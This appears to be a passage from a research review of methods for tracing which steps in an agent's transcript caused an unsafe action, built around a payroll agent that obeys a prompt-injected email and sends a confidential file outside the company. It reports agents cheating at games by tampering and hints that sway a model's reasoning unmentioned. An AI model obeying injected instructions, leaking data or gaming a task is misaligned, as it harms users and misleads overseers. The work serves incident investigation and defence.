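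The insertion results are a good reason to distrust handwritten placeholders for the agent's own steps, but I wouldn't conclude from them that masking scores are too small. The distinction between text the agent wrote and text someone else wrote is less useful for emails and tool results, since the agent didn't write the originals either.

### A hint that works a little at a time

A second experiment in *Thought Branches* is much closer to masking. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the wrong answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked one piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

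They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first sentence of that reasoning and had it complete the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The share of completions that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. Hinted reasoning contained the word "Wait" 30% less often.

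*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an independent write-up, found duplicate questions in the data and recalculated the results for 28 distinct ones. Without the hint, the model gave the hinted answer 30.3% of the time with none of the reasoning and 99.3% of the time with all of it.

That last condition is a masking test, because it deletes the hint and keeps everything the model wrote afterwards. Leave-one-out would give the hint a score of less than one percentage point, although its total effect in these runs was about 69 points. The payroll email and its plan illustrate the same problem, but here the effects were measured. The gap is large partly because Macar and colleagues chose reasoning that had ended in the hinted answer.

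Resampling doesn't find a decisive sentence here either. If 30 sentences raise the rate evenly from 30% to 99%, each adds 2.3 percentage points. With 100 rollouts at each position, chance alone can easily move the difference between neighbouring positions by seven points. An investigator would find no significant change at any sentence and might conclude that the reasoning didn't matter, even though nearly all of the hint's influence had passed through it.

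In the same write-up, two smaller models continued the 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning. One model's rate of giving the hinted answer rose from 29% to 93%, and the other's rose from 31% to 77%. Correct reasoning moved them about as strongly towards the correct answer, so these models largely follow whatever argument they receive. Long off-policy passages had a large effect here too.

An investigator with many runs can measure even small effects. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview a job candidate, using identical résumés under different names. They generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged over groups of similar sentences. Even the most influential group they list changed the rate of "yes" by only 7.5 percentage points. Sentences like "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99% of the time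 but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. An investigator of a single incident has only one recorded run, but could get more by running the same task again.

### How often is one sentence decisive?

Du and colleagues resampled 50 times from every step of a small model's solutions to maths problems. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of steps qualified, and fewer still when the model used its longer "thinking" mode.

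In that mode, 59% of wrong answers developed gradually and 24% came mainly from one sudden step. Without it, sudden steps were at least as common as gradual change. Reading the text was a poor way to find the steps that mattered. In one solution, the model wondered whether it had made an error in two sentences that looked almost alike, but one had no effect and the other raised the chance of the final answer from 52% to 94%.

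Du and colleagues also tested a hint, on questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. Only 15% of responses with the hint contained a consequential step, compared with 58% without it. In their example, the answer was almost certain from the first sentence, unlike the gradual rise that Macar and colleagues reported in *Thought Branches*. Du and colleagues left the hint in the question while they resampled, so it could determine the answer by itself, whereas Macar and colleagues had deleted it, so it could affect the answer only through the reasoning. Whether a cause seems to act suddenly or gradually therefore depends partly on whether it stays in the prompt during resampling.

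### Agents that use tools

In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended resampling to agents that read prompt injections while working with simulated banking, messaging, office and travel tools. They restarted each agent from just after it had read the injection and measured what share of the variation in outcomes was already fixed by then. The share is 1 if each situation either always leads to the harmful action or never does, and 0 if all situations carry the same risk.

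For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the share was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it. Jia and colleagues then restarted the agent partway through its reasoning in the banking tasks. The first 30% of the reasoning settled 36% of the variation that remained after the agent read the injection. The first half settled 55%, and the first 70% settled 62%. A sudden turn at a different point in each run would produce the same averages, so they don't show that each decision formed gradually. For a larger model, the figures were 30%, 32% and 66%, so some of its decisions formed late. Jia and colleagues resampled the reasoning at only one step of each run.

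In one run, the injection told the agent to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had discussed only last month's bill and whether the user's message was a test. No annotator could have identified the decision from that text, because it didn't mention a password or the injection. Yet the agent changed the password in that run and in all four continuations from that point.

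Closed models usually can't be restarted in the middle of their reasoning, so in January 2026 Gerson and Aditya resampled whole actions instead. Their agents played tic-tac-toe on a large board against a strong program and could cheat by tampering with the game. The researchers resampled each action 20 times in a handful of runs. In the runs where OpenAI's o3 ended up cheating, the most influential action was an early attempt to read the opponent's source code. This attempt made cheating more likely even though it returned only an error message, which gave the agent no useful information.

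GPT-5 had no such turning point. In one run it changed course gradually, through ordinary actions such as starting a practice game. In another, the decisive action was loading the game's hint program directly, which avoided the penalty for asking for hints, but the agent never repeated that action in 20 attempts. Gerson and Aditya consider this a weakness of the method, because a high score may reflect one rare choice and reveal little about how the model usually behaves. The rare choice may still be the right answer for someone investigating a single incident, since it is where that run went wrong. But blocking that action will prevent few future cases if the agent usually cheats in other ways.

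## Replaying an agent and its tools from an earlier step

An investigator needs only the earlier text to restart a model in the middle of its reasoning. Redoing an action also requires restoring the agent's environment, because the agent may already have changed files, updated a database or sent messages. To measure how much the payroll agent's plan mattered, the investigator gives the agent the record up to the email, along with the inbox and files as they were at that moment. The investigator then runs the agent 100 times from there, and another 100 times with its original plan in place. The plan's effect is the difference between the two rates of sending.

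This procedure, called replay, measures a total effect, as resampling does. The result depends on how accurately the investigator restores the earlier state and which runs they use for comparison.

### Five kinds of change

Shah built Causal Agent Replay, an open-source program released in June 2026, around five operations:

| Operation | Example from the payroll case |
|---|---|
| Redo the agent's action | The agent writes a new plan after reading the email |
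| Force a chosen action | A plan that leaves the file out replaces the agent's own |
| Replace a tool result | An ordinary invoice replaces the malicious email |
| Edit the history | The record now includes a rule against sending files to strangers |
| Change the model | A different model takes over after the email |

Shah bases attribution on redoing, which is resampling applied to a whole action. A user-supplied function then scores each outcome. Shah prefers this function to be a fixed rule rather than an AI judge, because judges make errors. In the payroll case, a rule could check whether any outgoing message contains the file.

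### Why harmless early steps appear to matter

Shah scores a step by keeping the earlier steps as recorded, redoing the step many times, and comparing the share of bad outcomes with the recorded run, which ended badly. But redoing an early step also redoes every later step, including the crucial one. If the payroll agent opens the inbox again, it may never read the malicious email, and even if it does, it writes a new plan.

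The next table shows the results for the original six-step run. The last column instead compares runs that redo the step with runs that keep it.

| Step | Chance of sending if redone | Chance if kept | Fall from the recorded run | Kept minus redone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Opens the inbox | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 3. Reads the email | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 4. Writes the plan | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
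| 5. Opens the file | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 6. Sends it | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Opening the inbox has a larger effect than the plan when both are measured against the recorded run. Shah therefore ignores the size of the effects and selects the point of commitment, the last step whose effect is distinguishable from zero. Shen and colleagues use the other comparison to divide the loss among steps. It doesn't need this rule, because it gives opening the inbox a score of zero and the plan the highest score. It requires running the agent from before and after each step, but the runs that keep one step also serve as the runs that redo the next.

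### The answer changes with the number of reruns

Whether an effect is distinguishable from zero depends on how many times the investigator reruns the agent. Shah calculates a confidence interval for each effect with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the reruns to see how much the result varies. In the standard version at the 95% level, with 20 or more reruns, the interval excludes zero only if at least four of them avoid the harm. Here is how often the rule would select each step in the payroll case:

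| Reruns per step | Step 4 (plan) | Step 5 (opens file) | Step 6 (sends) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 5% | under 1% |
| 100 | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| 500 | under 1% | 1% | 99% |

With 20 reruns, the rule nearly always selects the plan, which is the most useful answer. With 500, it selects the sending step, because the agent decides not to send in about 10 of them. The extra reruns therefore lead the investigator to a step that hardly mattered. Requiring a minimum effect, such as ten percentage points, would prevent this.

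An unreliable judge causes a similar error. If it mislabels 2% of harmful runs as harmless, 500 harmful reruns from any point will include about ten that appear harmless. The rule would then select the last step tested, even if that step had no effect.

### Two tests with known answers

Shah tested the program on two small artificial models. In one, the second of three steps determined the outcome. The rule selected that step, and redoing the third had no significant effect.

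In the other, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and a third step was irrelevant. Shah gives the total effect as 0.91, which implies that each of the two steps goes wrong in 30% of redraws (1 − 0.3² = 0.91). Redoing the earlier step also redoes the later one, so its effect is the full 0.91. Redoing only the later step has an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total. The rule would select the later step, although both were equally necessary for the failure.

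For such cases, Shah estimates Shapley values by holding different sets of steps at their recorded actions and rerunning the rest. In one test, the estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, against exact values of 0.455, 0.455 and 0. This confirms that the program does the arithmetic correctly, but neither test involved a language model or a real tool, so they don't show how accurate it is on agent transcripts.

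### Instructions the agent always obeys

Redoing a step can change the outcome only if the agent might decide differently. Suppose a more obedient payroll agent reads every message in the inbox and sends the file in 999 of 1,000 runs after reading the malicious email. Redoing the steps where it makes its plan, opens the file or sends it would change almost nothing. Restarting before the agent opened the inbox wouldn't help either, because it would read the same email again. An investigator who only redid the agent's steps might conclude that nothing in the run had caused the harm.

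Replacing the email that contains the injection with an ordinary invoice would reveal the cause at once, since the agent would then have no reason to send the file. Investigators therefore need to change the outside text the agent read as well as rerun the agent's own steps. This matters most for agents that are easiest to manipulate, because their decisions vary least after they read an injection.

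*ExpGuard* (2026) applies this kind of test to an agent's stored memories. It restores the agent to a point just before the agent might reuse a suspect memory, replaces that memory with a neutral version, and keeps the task, the tools and all other memories the same. A language model writes the neutral versions under fixed instructions, without using the replay results, so nobody can adjust the wording until it produces the expected effect. The choice of what counts as neutral still influences the result.

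### Correcting a step to see whether the run recovers

Other researchers use replay to test corrections. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edits the plans and instructions of an agent that coordinates a team of other agents. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries a correction at a suspected step and uses the result to revise the diagnosis. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri and colleagues) replaces single steps.

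| Method | What it changes | How it determines the new outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoVer | The coordinator's plan or an instruction | Runs the rest three times | 17.6% to 49.0% of reruns succeeded |
| REFLECT | Adds a repair message to the recorded conversation | Runs the agent again | Located errors more accurately than other methods with the same auditing model, on four test sets |
| CausalFlow | One step | Runs the rest for programming tasks, predicts it for the others | Repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) |

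These results aren't comparable, because REFLECT's measures how well errors were found and the other two measure how well runs were repaired. DoVer's success rate was 17.6% on tasks from the Who&When dataset, 27.5% on easier general tasks and 49.0% on maths problems. Its agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so agents with current models would probably do better.

Ma and colleagues also recognise that an experiment can fail without disproving the diagnosis. In one run, they told a web-browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down only one page, so they counted the test as inconclusive. In another run, the diagnosis was that the agent hadn't found a file, but the agent had already opened that file. It followed the instruction to open the file and still failed, which refuted the diagnosis. Of 234 edits on the web and general tasks, 49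 confirmed the diagnosis, 16 partly confirmed it, 46 refuted it and 123 were inconclusive. Three of the inconclusive cases became solvable after the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files.

CausalFlow's figure relies heavily on prediction. It ran the corrected program against tests only for its 201 repairs of programming tasks. For the other 354 repairs, a language model judged whether the correction would have led to the right answer. Bonagiri and colleagues checked samples from two sets of web-search tasks by hand and found that the model was right in 20 of 22 clear cases on one set and 25 of 29 on the other. The model was fairly accurate, but the check covered whether the final answers were right, not whether the agent would have reached them.

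The model that wrote the corrections also saw the correct answer to the task, but was told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the success rate of its corrections fell from 63% to 41% on one set of web-search tasks, so some of the corrections probably worked only because the model had seen the answer.

This problem could be much worse for unsafe actions, because the investigator always knows which action to prevent. Adding "never send payroll data to anyone outside the company" when the agent opens the inbox would probably prevent the unsafe action, but that doesn't make opening the inbox a mistake. *ReplayRCA* limits this problem by allowing only one replacement action and removing free text from it, so a model can't pass advice to the agent that continues the run.

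### How often would the run have recovered anyway?

An agent may succeed on a rerun without any correction. DoVer counts a diagnosis as confirmed if at least two of three reruns succeed. If an agent has a 30% chance of recovering by itself in each rerun, a wrong diagnosis will be confirmed about 22% of the time. DoVer compares the edited runs with the original failure rather than with unedited reruns, so its results don't show how many runs would have recovered anyway. In an experiment that *ReplayRCA* cites, reruns without guidance repaired 6.9% of failures, but the rate for DoVer's tasks could be quite different.

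*ReplayRCA* measures this rate directly. Its agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. For each proposed correction, the program restores the earlier state and runs the agent five times with the correction and five times with its original action, then subtracts the original action's success rate from the correction's. Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models at proposing corrections, raised the success rate by an average of 51.3 percentage points over 62 failures. There were five failures that no model could repair.

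*ReplayRCA* first removed runs whose outcome didn't repeat reliably. It started with 78 failures and 65 successes, and replayed each run five times from its first irreversible action, keeping the agent's own choice. It kept a failure only if at most one replay succeeded, and a success only if at least four did. This removed 16 failures and 24 successes. The 51.3 points therefore apply only to failures that recur nearly every time, but someone investigating a real incident can't discard it for being rare.

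*Before the Fall* reports unstable runs as a separate result. It compares an agent's chance of failing from different points in a run with its chance of failing from the start. Of 25 natural failures by small local models, 13 became more likely partway through the run. Another 5 were likely from the start, so no later step explains them. The other 7 were too unstable to classify. Of 50 runs in which the researchers had introduced a mild fault, 23 were unstable.

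### The case for running the experiment

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argued in November 2026 that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should test the claim by replay. The investigator restores a saved state, changes only the suspected part of the history, and lets the agent continue. The investigator should also report how closely an unedited replay matches the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a less demanding method if researchers had first validated it against replay experiments, so masking could qualify if its scores reliably predicted replay results.

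They distinguish four ways to alter the history:

| Alteration | Example from the payroll case | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repair an error | Replace the plan with one that leaves the file out | Whether the error mattered |
| Change the source | Present the email's request as the user's own | Whether the agent responds to who is speaking |
| Substitute neutral text | Replace old messages with harmless ones of the same length | Whether the content mattered, or only its length |
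| Insert an error | Add the malicious email to a run that didn't contain it | Whether the text can cause the harm |

### Identical copies that behaved differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested whether restoring a saved state recreates the original conditions. They used AgentCE-Bench, a test environment whose tools can be set to fail at random, and saved 24 states. They replaced the language model with a fixed program, so any difference had to come from the environment. They then compared what happened after each restoration with what had happened in the original run.

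| How they recreated the state | Runs that differed, 5% tool failures | Runs that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Restored the snapshot | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored the snapshot and its place in the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Repeated all the earlier actions | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots matched the saved states in every detail they recorded, but they omitted the position in the random stream, the sequence of numbers that determines whether each tool call fails. After a restoration, the program started again at the beginning of the sequence, so different calls failed. The usual check, restoring several copies and comparing them with each other, would have missed the fault because the copies all had the same error and agreed in all 24 states.

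None of these differences changed the final result, because the program repeated any call that failed. A language model might react differently. For example, the payroll agent may reconsider sending the file if its first attempt fails. Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't measured how often such differences change a real agent's behavior.

How much an exact match matters depends on what the investigator wants to know. Estimating how often an agent sends the file requires tools that fail at the right rate, but they don't have to fail at the same moments as in the original run. If the copies share a starting position, however, the same tool calls fail in every rerun, so a hundred reruns would sample the model's choices a hundred times but cover only one pattern of tool failures.

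Other errors can remain hidden too. In AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the database files, but the software kept using an old copy in memory and gave no warning. They noticed only because they compared the contents. Before changing anything, *ReplayRCA* guards against such faults by repeating every recorded action and checking that each tool result is identical to the original. This is possible because its simulated shop contains no randomness. A real office system would rarely pass this test, since even a changed timestamp would count as a difference.

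### A pattern that came from the benchmark

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also show how finished transcripts can suggest a false cause. They asked which route leads to the most unsafe actions in ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent safety test runs in which harmful instructions reach the agent by different routes. In 84.9% of the unsafe runs they could classify, the instruction came in data returned by services, such as an email or a calendar entry. The rest involved local material, such as files and stored memories.

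The benchmark's designers delivered the attack through a service in 84.6% of the classified tasks. The result mostly reflects that choice, so it isn't a good reason for a company to concentrate on screening data from services. Attacks led to an unsafe action in 57.9% of runs when they came through a service and 56.5% when they came through local material. After adjusting for the kind of attack and the harmful behavior, Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated an odds ratio of 1.15, where 1 means no difference. The 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 2.02, so either route could be considerably more dangerous than the other.

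The moment when the agent first saw the harmful text was identifiable in 97% of the service runs but only 69% of the local ones. Among those runs, local material looks more dangerous (66% against 58%), but this comparison isn't reliable either, because the excluded runs may differ from the rest. Replaying the agent twice from the same state, with the same instruction placed once in an email and once in a local file, could settle the question.

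### When the original conditions are gone

Rerunning an agent with real tools, unlike rerunning it in a simulated shop, can repeat the harm. If an investigator reran the payroll agent 100 times with its real mail account, it might send the file to the stranger dozens more times. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for saving and restoring agents. Some save the conversation and the agent's progress, some save project files, and others save an entire virtual machine, including running programs. None of these snapshots reverses a payment or recalls an email. In one experiment, the researchers made an agent pay twice by restoring it to an earlier state.

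Restoring only part of the saved state can also create a situation that never occurred. Cline, a coding agent, lets users restore earlier files while keeping the later conversation. Wu and colleagues describe a coding agent that removes malware from a project, scans the project and records that it is clean. If someone then restores the old files but keeps the scan result, the agent may release the infected version as safe. An investigator who replayed the agent from this state would be studying its response to a false scan result.

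*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the conversation and the environment together, and reuses logged results from earlier tool calls instead of running the tools again. Because it is designed to help agents recover, it also gives the restored agent a summary of what went wrong. An investigator would have to leave that summary out, because the original agent did not have it.

The safest approach is to replace real tools with imitations, as Shah does. An imitation mail tool can record the message and report success without sending anything. Tools that read data are harder to imitate, because the agent may request data it didn't request in the original run. If the payroll agent searches the staff directory for the stranger's address and the original log contains no such search, the investigator has to rebuild the directory or guess what it would have returned. That guess could determine whether the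 agent sends the file.

The model itself may not give the same answer twice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four replies they could compare matched the original. On a system they controlled, all 34 replies matched. Hosted services typically process many requests together, which can change tiny rounding errors and occasionally make the model choose a different word. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time gives identical output if the seed is fixed. If the model doesn't repeat exactly, an investigator can't recover what this run would have done after a change, but can still estimate how often the agent causes harm, as long as the company still runs the same model.

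Once a company retires the model, an outside investigator can't make even that estimate. Running a newer model from the saved state, Shah's fifth operation, measures the effect of changing the model. Suppose the original payroll agent sent the file in 40 of 100 runs after reading the email, and its successor does so in 1 of 100. Replacing the email would hardly change the successor's behavior, but this wouldn't show that the email had no effect on the original agent. Anyone who has kept a copy of an open-weight model can still run it years later. With a closed model, the investigator has to finish the replays before the company withdraws it or persuade the company to keep it available.

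## What the methods cost on a long trajectory

An investigator may have only a few weeks before a company retires the model, so the amount of computation a method needs matters as well as its accuracy. On a run of 200 steps, incremental attribution requires reading about 140,000 tokens, leave-one-out requires reading about 10 million, and redoing every step 20 times requires writing about 80 million. Researchers have found ways to reduce this computation, but each relies on an assumption about the causes that can easily be false for an agent's transcript.

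### Counting tokens for 200 steps

Suppose the payroll agent's run has 200 steps, and in each step the agent writes 200 tokens and its tools return 300. The transcript is then 100,000 tokens long, and the message that sends the file adds another 200 tokens.

A language model's calculations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a program can store them and reuse them for any text that begins the same way. Incremental attribution benefits most because each partial record extends the previous one. The model processes the 100,000 tokens once and scores the 200-token action after each of the 200 steps, which adds 40,000 tokens. Without stored calculations, it would process every partial record from the beginning, about 10 million tokens in all.

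Reusing earlier computation saves only about half the tokens in leave-one-out, because the model has to reread every step after the one removed. That is 199 steps when the first step is removed, 198 for the second, and so on down to none for the last, which adds up to 19,900 steps, or 9.95 million tokens. Scoring the action each time and reading the full transcript once bring the total to about 10.1 million.

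An investigator can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders instead of all of them. Each time a step is added, the model has to process again the steps that follow it in the transcript, which are about half of those present so far. One order therefore uses about 5 million tokens, and 20 orders use about 100 million. Even with 20 orders, the estimates are rough. For the two emails that work only together, the true value is 0.425 and the standard error is about 0.1.

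An investigator can't reuse stored calculations when learning a mask, because every round changes the mask throughout the transcript. Each round needs a forward pass, in which the model reads the text, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes about twice as much computation. On a transcript of 100,000 tokens, Dynamask's usual 1,000 rounds would therefore take as much computation as reading 300 million tokens. The investigator also needs the model's weights and enough memory for a backward pass over the whole transcript.

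Rerunning the agent takes more compute because each rollout has to carry out all the remaining steps. If the new runs last as long as the original, a rollout from the first step takes 200 steps, one from the second takes 199, and so on, which adds up to 20,100 steps for one rollout from each position. With 20 rollouts from each position, the agent carries out 402,000 steps and writes about 80 million tokens.

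| Method | Cost for one 200-step run | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental attribution | 140,000 tokens read | Token probabilities |
| Leave-one-out | 10 million tokens read | Token probabilities |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | 100 million tokens read | Token probabilities |
| Learned mask, 1,000 rounds | Equal to 300 million tokens read | Model weights |
| Redoing every step, 20 rollouts | 80 million tokens written, 120 million read from tools | The agent and a copy of its environment |

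A model writes much more slowly than it reads, because it produces tokens one at a time but can read many at once. Tool calls also add time. If each step takes ten seconds, 402,000 steps take 47 days in sequence, or about 11 hours with 100 copies of the agent and its office running in parallel. For 1,000 transcripts of this length, leave-one-out would read 10 billion tokens, and the reruns would write 80 billion.

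### How many rollouts are enough

Twenty rollouts can find only large effects. Suppose a step raises the chance of sending the file from 0.45 to 0.55. To measure this, the investigator compares rollouts that start just before the step with rollouts that start just after it. The number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two chances. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here, n = 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390. With only 20 rollouts in each group, the investigator would detect the change about one time in ten.

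Running 390 rollouts from each of the 200 positions would take 7.8 million steps and about 1.6 billion tokens. Even then, a 5% false alarm rate over 200 steps would produce about ten false alarms if none of the steps mattered. Requiring stronger evidence to correct for this raises the number of rollouts needed to about 1,000 per group.

Large effects take far fewer rollouts to detect. By the same formula, about 15 per group are enough for the malicious email in the original payroll run (0.02 to 0.40), and about 9 per group are enough for the plan (0.40 to 0.93).

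It is sensible to pick a few suspect steps with a method that needs little compute, then test only those by rerunning the agent. Testing five steps with 390 rollouts per group means running about 390,000 agent steps if the five are spread evenly over the run, which is no more than testing every step with 20 rollouts. But this works only if the true cause is among the five, and leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in just 54% of unsafe runs.

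### A3Bench and the question an auditor asks

One way to choose suspect steps with little compute is to ask a narrower question. Liu and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that cancels a reservation. An auditor could ask which rule governed the cancellation, and the answer would be a clause in the airline's policy, or where the reservation number came from, and the answer would be the customer's message. A method that looks for the single most important step can't answer both questions correctly.

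Their benchmark, A3Bench, contains 1,396 questions about runs from customer-service tests and AgentDojo. Some ask which policy governed an action or where a value came from, and others ask how an earlier failure spread or what led to unsafe behaviour. Each question has one labelled source. GPT-5.6 drafted the labels and people reviewed them. For 246 questions (17.6%), at least one reviewer objected to the labelled source, in each case because another answer was also plausible.

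Their method uses small open-weight models, so it needs no access to the model that acted. It works as follows:

1. The small model reads the transcript and chooses between the recorded action and an alternative that fits the question. For unsafe behaviour, the alternative is to avoid the action and follow the safety rules.
2. It does this a second time with the labels A and B swapped, so that a preference for one letter cancels out.
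3. One backward pass measures how sensitive the preference for the recorded action is to each token in the transcript.
4. The method multiplies each token's sensitivity by exp(R/τ), where R is the token's similarity in meaning to the question and τ is a setting.
5. It adds up the scores within each step and divides by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long steps don't win merely because they are long.

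The fourth step can outweigh the third. For two of the three small models, τ is 0.1, so a 0.3 increase in a token's similarity multiplies its score by about 20. High similarity helps to find text about the right subject, but it is weak evidence that the text influenced the agent.

The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Leave-one-out and incremental attribution needed about 41 forward passes per question, and ContextCite used 64. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled source first, with the seconds per question in brackets.

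| Small model | Gradient method | Leave-one-out | ContextCite | Incremental attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 37.8% (2.1) | 45.2% (9.6) | 42.4% (9.9) | 25.9% (6.1) |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 57.3% (2.8) | 32.5% (12.9) | 37.6% (16.0) | 0.1% (7.1) |
| SmolLM3-3B | 53.5% (2.4) | 34.3% (11.1) | 36.9% (11.2) | 6.5% (6.3) |

The gradient method was about four and a half times as fast as leave-one-out, a smaller speedup than you would expect from using 3 passes instead of 41. It was less accurate than leave-one-out with Qwen but more accurate with the other two models. It had an advantage in this comparison, because the other methods never receive the question. On a 200-step run, it would use about as much compute as reading half a million tokens, or a twentieth of what leave-one-out would use.

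Liu and colleagues confirmed that the question matters by changing it while keeping the run and the action the same. The mean reciprocal rank of the labelled source fell from 0.67 with the original question to 0.51 with a vague one, and to 0.36 with a valid question about a different aspect of the action. The rankings from that last question reached 0.70 when scored against the source for that question.

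In the full system, three small models rank the steps. If all three rank the same step first, the system accepts it. Otherwise, another small model chooses among their top candidates. The system found the labelled source for 64.5% of 1,041 questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models that simply read the transcript. The system took 7.4 seconds per question, compared with 14.1 for Claude and 10.5 for GPT-4.1, the fastest of the large models from outside providers.

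| Question | Small models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| How a failure spread | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where a value came from | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| What led to unsafe behaviour | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The last row matters most for investigating an unsafe action. In that row, Claude made 3 errors in 249 questions and the small models made 13. The unsafe runs all come from AgentDojo, where the cause is often a conspicuous injected instruction, so both would probably make more errors on real incidents. The small models' overall lead is also fragile. Without the disputed questions, they were right 70.4% of the time and Claude 67.9%, but Claude was slightly ahead when the four kinds of question counted equally. All the large models in the comparison were older than GPT-5.6, which drafted the labels.

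Liu and colleagues say that their method traces an action's basis in the visible record, not its causes inside the model. In the payroll case, the method could correctly identify the email as the first place the file was requested, even if the agent would have sent the file anyway.

### Testing fewer combinations

Other methods save work by testing fewer versions of the transcript. ContextCite tests random subsets of the steps. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) explains that ContextCite then fits a formula that adds up a weight for each step present. The fit penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. This is why 64 subsets can be enough for 200 steps. If each subset contains half of the steps, the model reads about 3.2 million tokens, a third as many as with leave-one-out.

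ContextCite assumes that few steps matter and that their effects add up. The two redundant emails violate the second assumption. The best-fitting additive formula gives each email a weight of 0.45 and predicts an impossible probability of 1.175 when both are present, while the actual probability is 0.95. The ranking is still useful here, because both emails score well above a harmless one.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out for models that answer questions from documents. It stores calculations for reuse, removes whole paragraphs first, and then examines single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. It can also replace a large model with a smaller one from the same family. Together, these techniques made the calculation more than 300 times as fast.

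On the payroll run, the method could remove 20 groups of ten steps one at a time, keep the best four groups and test their 40 steps individually. This would take about 1.5 million tokens instead of 10 million. Using a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion would also cut the computation per token about ninefold.

The grouping assumes that removing ten steps together has about the same effect as the sum of removing each one. On one set of questions, the correlation between a paragraph's score and the total for its sentences was 0.97. Agent transcripts contain more repetition than encyclopedia articles, so the match could be worse for them. If two redundant emails are in different groups, removing either group alone changes nothing, and the method may discard both. A group can also look unimportant because its members' effects cancel out, as with TimeSHAP's block of old events.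 AttriBoT is designed to reproduce leave-one-out scores, so it also reproduces their errors.

TracLLM handles redundancy better. It divides the text into groups, estimates a Shapley value for each, keeps the K groups with the highest values, splits them in half and repeats until each group contains one piece of text. With K = 5, the 200 steps would need six rounds. Without reusing stored calculations, each random order would take about 1.1 million tokens, compared with 10 million for Shapley values on single steps.

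Wang and colleagues tested this on documents of roughly 10,000 to 18,000 words, into which they had inserted a malicious instruction five times. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 read the documents. The table gives the ranges over three datasets. Precision is the share of selected passages that contained part of the instruction.

| Method | Precision | Seconds per document |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 |
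| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68–0.79 | 418–1,043 |
| ContextCite, 500 subsets | 0.72–0.90 | 362–648 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 359–645 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94–0.98 | 4–5 |

Leave-one-out failed because removing one copy of the instruction left four others in place. Showing the model one passage at a time worked as well as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time. It succeeded because each copy was enough to produce the wrong answer by itself. It would fail for causes that work only together, such as one text that names Bob's favourite phrase and another that orders the model to output it. On the payroll run, this test would process only about 140,000 tokens, so it is worth trying first.

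Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM finds every responsible text if K is at least the number of responsible texts and the output either requires all of them or requires only one, no matter which. The proof doesn't cover a mixture of these two cases. For example, the payroll agent's output might require the request for the file plus either of two emails that give the outside address.

### Searching by halves

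Bisection takes even less computation. The investigator restarts the agent from the middle of the run. If the agent already sends the file in most rollouts, the search continues in the earlier half. Otherwise, it continues in the later half. Eight restart points are enough for 200 steps. With 390 rollouts at each point and about 100 remaining steps on average, this takes roughly 312,000 steps instead of 7.8 million.

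The search finds only one point where the chance of sending crosses one half. In the payroll case, that point is the plan, so the search would not report the email's effect. If the chance rises, falls and rises again, the search may find either rise and miss the other.

Deleting half of the transcript at a time has similar problems. If two redundant emails are in different halves, deleting either half has no effect, so the investigator can't tell which half to search next. If the action required both emails, deleting either half prevents it, and the search will find only one of them.

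A language model can also search for the error by repeatedly choosing which half of the transcript contains it. Liu and colleagues reproduce results from the Who&When study in which GPT-4o found the exact step this way in 16.6% of the short runs and 6.9% of the long ones, which is close to random choice. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, but the method still has the weakness that one wrong choice early on rules out the true step.

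### Learning what successful runs look like

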